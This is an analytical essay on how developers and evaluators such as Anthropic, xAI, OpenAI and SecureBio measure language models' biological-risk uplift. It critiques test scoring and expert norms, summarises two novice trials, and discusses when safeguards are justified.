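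Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, a weaker claim than saying the model had crossed the threshold. The decision drew on more than question-and-answer tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, say Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to it.

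One of those trials did have a numerical threshold, but outsiders couldn't interpret it because Anthropic hadn't published the range of the scale. People using only the internet scored 25% on a planning task, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%.

### Grok 4 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5

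In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk tests from xAI. Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported scores for two versions of the model and called its performance on two of the tests "superhuman".

| Test | Grok 4, developer version | Grok 4, web version | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
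| WMDP, biology | 87% | 88% | |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85% | |

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The card gives no expert norm for it and no chance baseline for any of the tests. It also omits the number of experts who produced the two norms it does use.

xAI's comparison of Grok 4 with experts on the virology test is doubtful. xAI used only the questions without images, so Grok 4 and the experts answered different sets. Grok 4's 60% is also suspiciously close to the 59% that o1 and o3 scored on the single-answer version. If xAI used that version too, it compared Grok 4's score on an easier test with the experts' score on a harder one. Grok 4 might well have beaten the experts on the harder version, as o3 did, but the card's figures would exaggerate its lead.

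On BioLP-Bench, the lead is only 6 to 9 points. A panel of a few experts could have a larger margin of error than that, so "superhuman" may overstate the result.

xAI acted on the scores by adding filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It also cautioned that a high score indicates a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

By mid-2026, OpenAI was relying less on ordinary multiple choice. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, lists six tests in its risk assessment. Only one is ordinary multiple choice. Two require written answers, one is select-all-that-apply, and the other two test design and prediction. One of the written tests has 108 questions that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to make them harder and more realistic.

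OpenAI set numerical thresholds for two of the tests, and neither threshold comes from an expert norm. In the first test, the model has to identify the one correct candidate among five without knowing how many are correct. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level for concern, reasoning that errors compound over a long project. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step succeeds half the time, compared with 59% if each step succeeds 90% of the time.

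The chance baseline for this test depends on what a guesser assumes. A guesser who always picks one candidate is right 20% of the time, so a score of 50% becomes 37.5% after correction. A guesser who chooses at random among all possible combinations is right about 3% of the time, so the same score becomes 48%. The card's description of the test doesn't include either baseline.

On the second test, OpenAI's threshold was beating a free design program 80% of the time, and the model fell significantly short. OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5.5, the general model it was based on, so missing one threshold was not enough to rule out the danger. OpenAI limited access to approved organisations.

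### SecureBio's assessments in 2026

SecureBio tests models for developers before release. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it used select-all questions and written answers, which are hard to get right by guessing. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio's assessment of a pre-release version in April 2026. The figures for Sol come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and exclude runs with OpenAI's Codex software, which lets a model work as an agent.

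| Test | Format | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all | 56.2% | about 60% |
| World-Class Bio | Written answers | 53.2% | about 68% |

Guessing can't explain the models' lead over experts on the virology test. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same test, say each question has 4 to 10 statements to judge true or false. Picking a combination of answers at random would score 6.7% with four statements and far less with ten. Even if every question had only four, correcting for guessing would lower GPT-5.5's score from 52.0% to 48.6% and the experts' from 22.1% to 16.5%.

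SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's virology score, based on at least ten runs of the test. That margin reflects how much the score varies when the model answers the same 322 questions again. A different set of 322 questions could change the score much more, since the standard error from sampling that many questions is about 2.8 points. For World-Class Bio, which has 96 questions, that standard error is about 5 points.

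SecureBio also puts GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile of experts on all four of its question-and-answer tests, meaning that it outscored every expert who took them. SecureBio notes one exception, an expert who scored higher on World-Class Bio but answered only two questions. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so luck had a large effect on their individual scores. An expert who would average 22% on the whole test has about a 5% chance of getting at least five out of ten right. The best score in a group of such experts could therefore be much higher than anyone's real ability, which makes outscoring all of them harder than beating their average.

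Refusals make models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a fourth test, about human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 65% of the remaining questions right, its score is 42% when refusals count as errors and 65% when they don't. The higher figure is fair only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. For a safety assessment, it would be better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

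These reports don't treat the scores as conclusive evidence of whether a model is dangerous. SecureBio's own biologists also questioned the models at length. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that its limited judgement meant people were still necessary. SecureBio's main concern about GPT-5.5 was that it might help expert actors plan, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices.

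### Trials of people with AI help

The novice thresholds are claims about people, so the most direct evidence comes from trials in which some people can use AI and others can't. Two trials published in 2026 used models from around mid-2025, which were already outscoring experts on the virology test. One found a large benefit and the other little.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on tasks that people can do on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered questions from six tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer tasks, each person either with AI or with only the internet.

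In the study, accuracy rose with AI from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly 3.4 times its original level. The headline result, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is based on an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported result.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts had scored 22.2%. Ratios between scores this low are sensitive to guessing. If random answers would earn 2%, correcting for guessing would raise the ratio between the two novice scores from 5.4 to about 8, although it would lower the higher score by only 1.5 points. The comparison with experts is also imperfect because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer.

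The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. A developer who tested only the model would have seen it beat the experts, but missed that novices using such models did not. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A model's own score can therefore overstate or understate what people achieve with it.

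*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without scientific instruction. Three of their five tasks formed the core of a complex virology procedure. The researchers chose AI models that had done well on biology tests and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests.

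Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

There were some signs of a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%. They also got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

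The participants' records suggest why good test scores didn't lead to more success in the laboratory. AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for another. Videos also show hand movements that questions and answers can't teach, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The two trials are compatible, since AI can raise novices' scores on written questions without making them much better at laboratory work, at least within eight weeks. But people who are more used to AI, or who use newer models, might benefit more. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 54% on the virology test, compared with 44% for o3. No one knows how much a 10-point gain would improve anyone's practical work.

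### Acting on imperfect scores

The main argument against acting on these scores is that developers may end up guarding against help that people can't use. Sceptics cited by Ho and Berg object that making a weapon takes physical skill that nobody can learn from text, and that it takes laboratories and equipment that are hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests cover these obstacles poorly, and Hong and colleagues' results fit the objection about physical skill.

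Safeguards also have drawbacks. Filters can block legitimate research, and limiting a model to approved organisations keeps it from other scientists who could use it well. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced around the time of Astra's cybersecurity assessment has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. If every new model outscores experts, a rule based on the expert norm will require safeguards for all of them, without distinguishing the more dangerous from the less dangerous.

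Adding a safeguard can be justified even when the model is probably not dangerous, because leaving out a needed safeguard can be much worse than adding an unneeded one. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm H if the model is dangerous. Adding it is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger is greater than C/H. If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the cost, that probability is only 0.1%. In the earlier example, even a score below the experts' left a 1.4% chance of danger, so the developer would need more evidence before leaving the safeguard out. A real safeguard would prevent only part of the harm, so the required probability would be higher, but the same reasoning applies.

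Ho and Berg defend Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in much the same way. They think existing tests make it plausible that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but don't provide strong evidence of it. They consider Anthropic largely justified in activating the protections because it couldn't rule the danger out.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because developers will probably have replaced the models used in a laboratory trial by the time the results come out. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Two months later, SecureBio was already testing GPT-5.5. A question-and-answer test can cover every new model before release. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each model.

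Trials can mislead too. Ho and Berg note that a trial might overstate the danger if the task is too simple or participants get equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and might understate it if the trial ends too soon or participants are less determined than an attacker. A weak trial result is therefore not enough to dismiss a high test score.

The decision also depends on whether the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters now and relax them if later trials find little danger. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has more reason to act on an ambiguous score before release.
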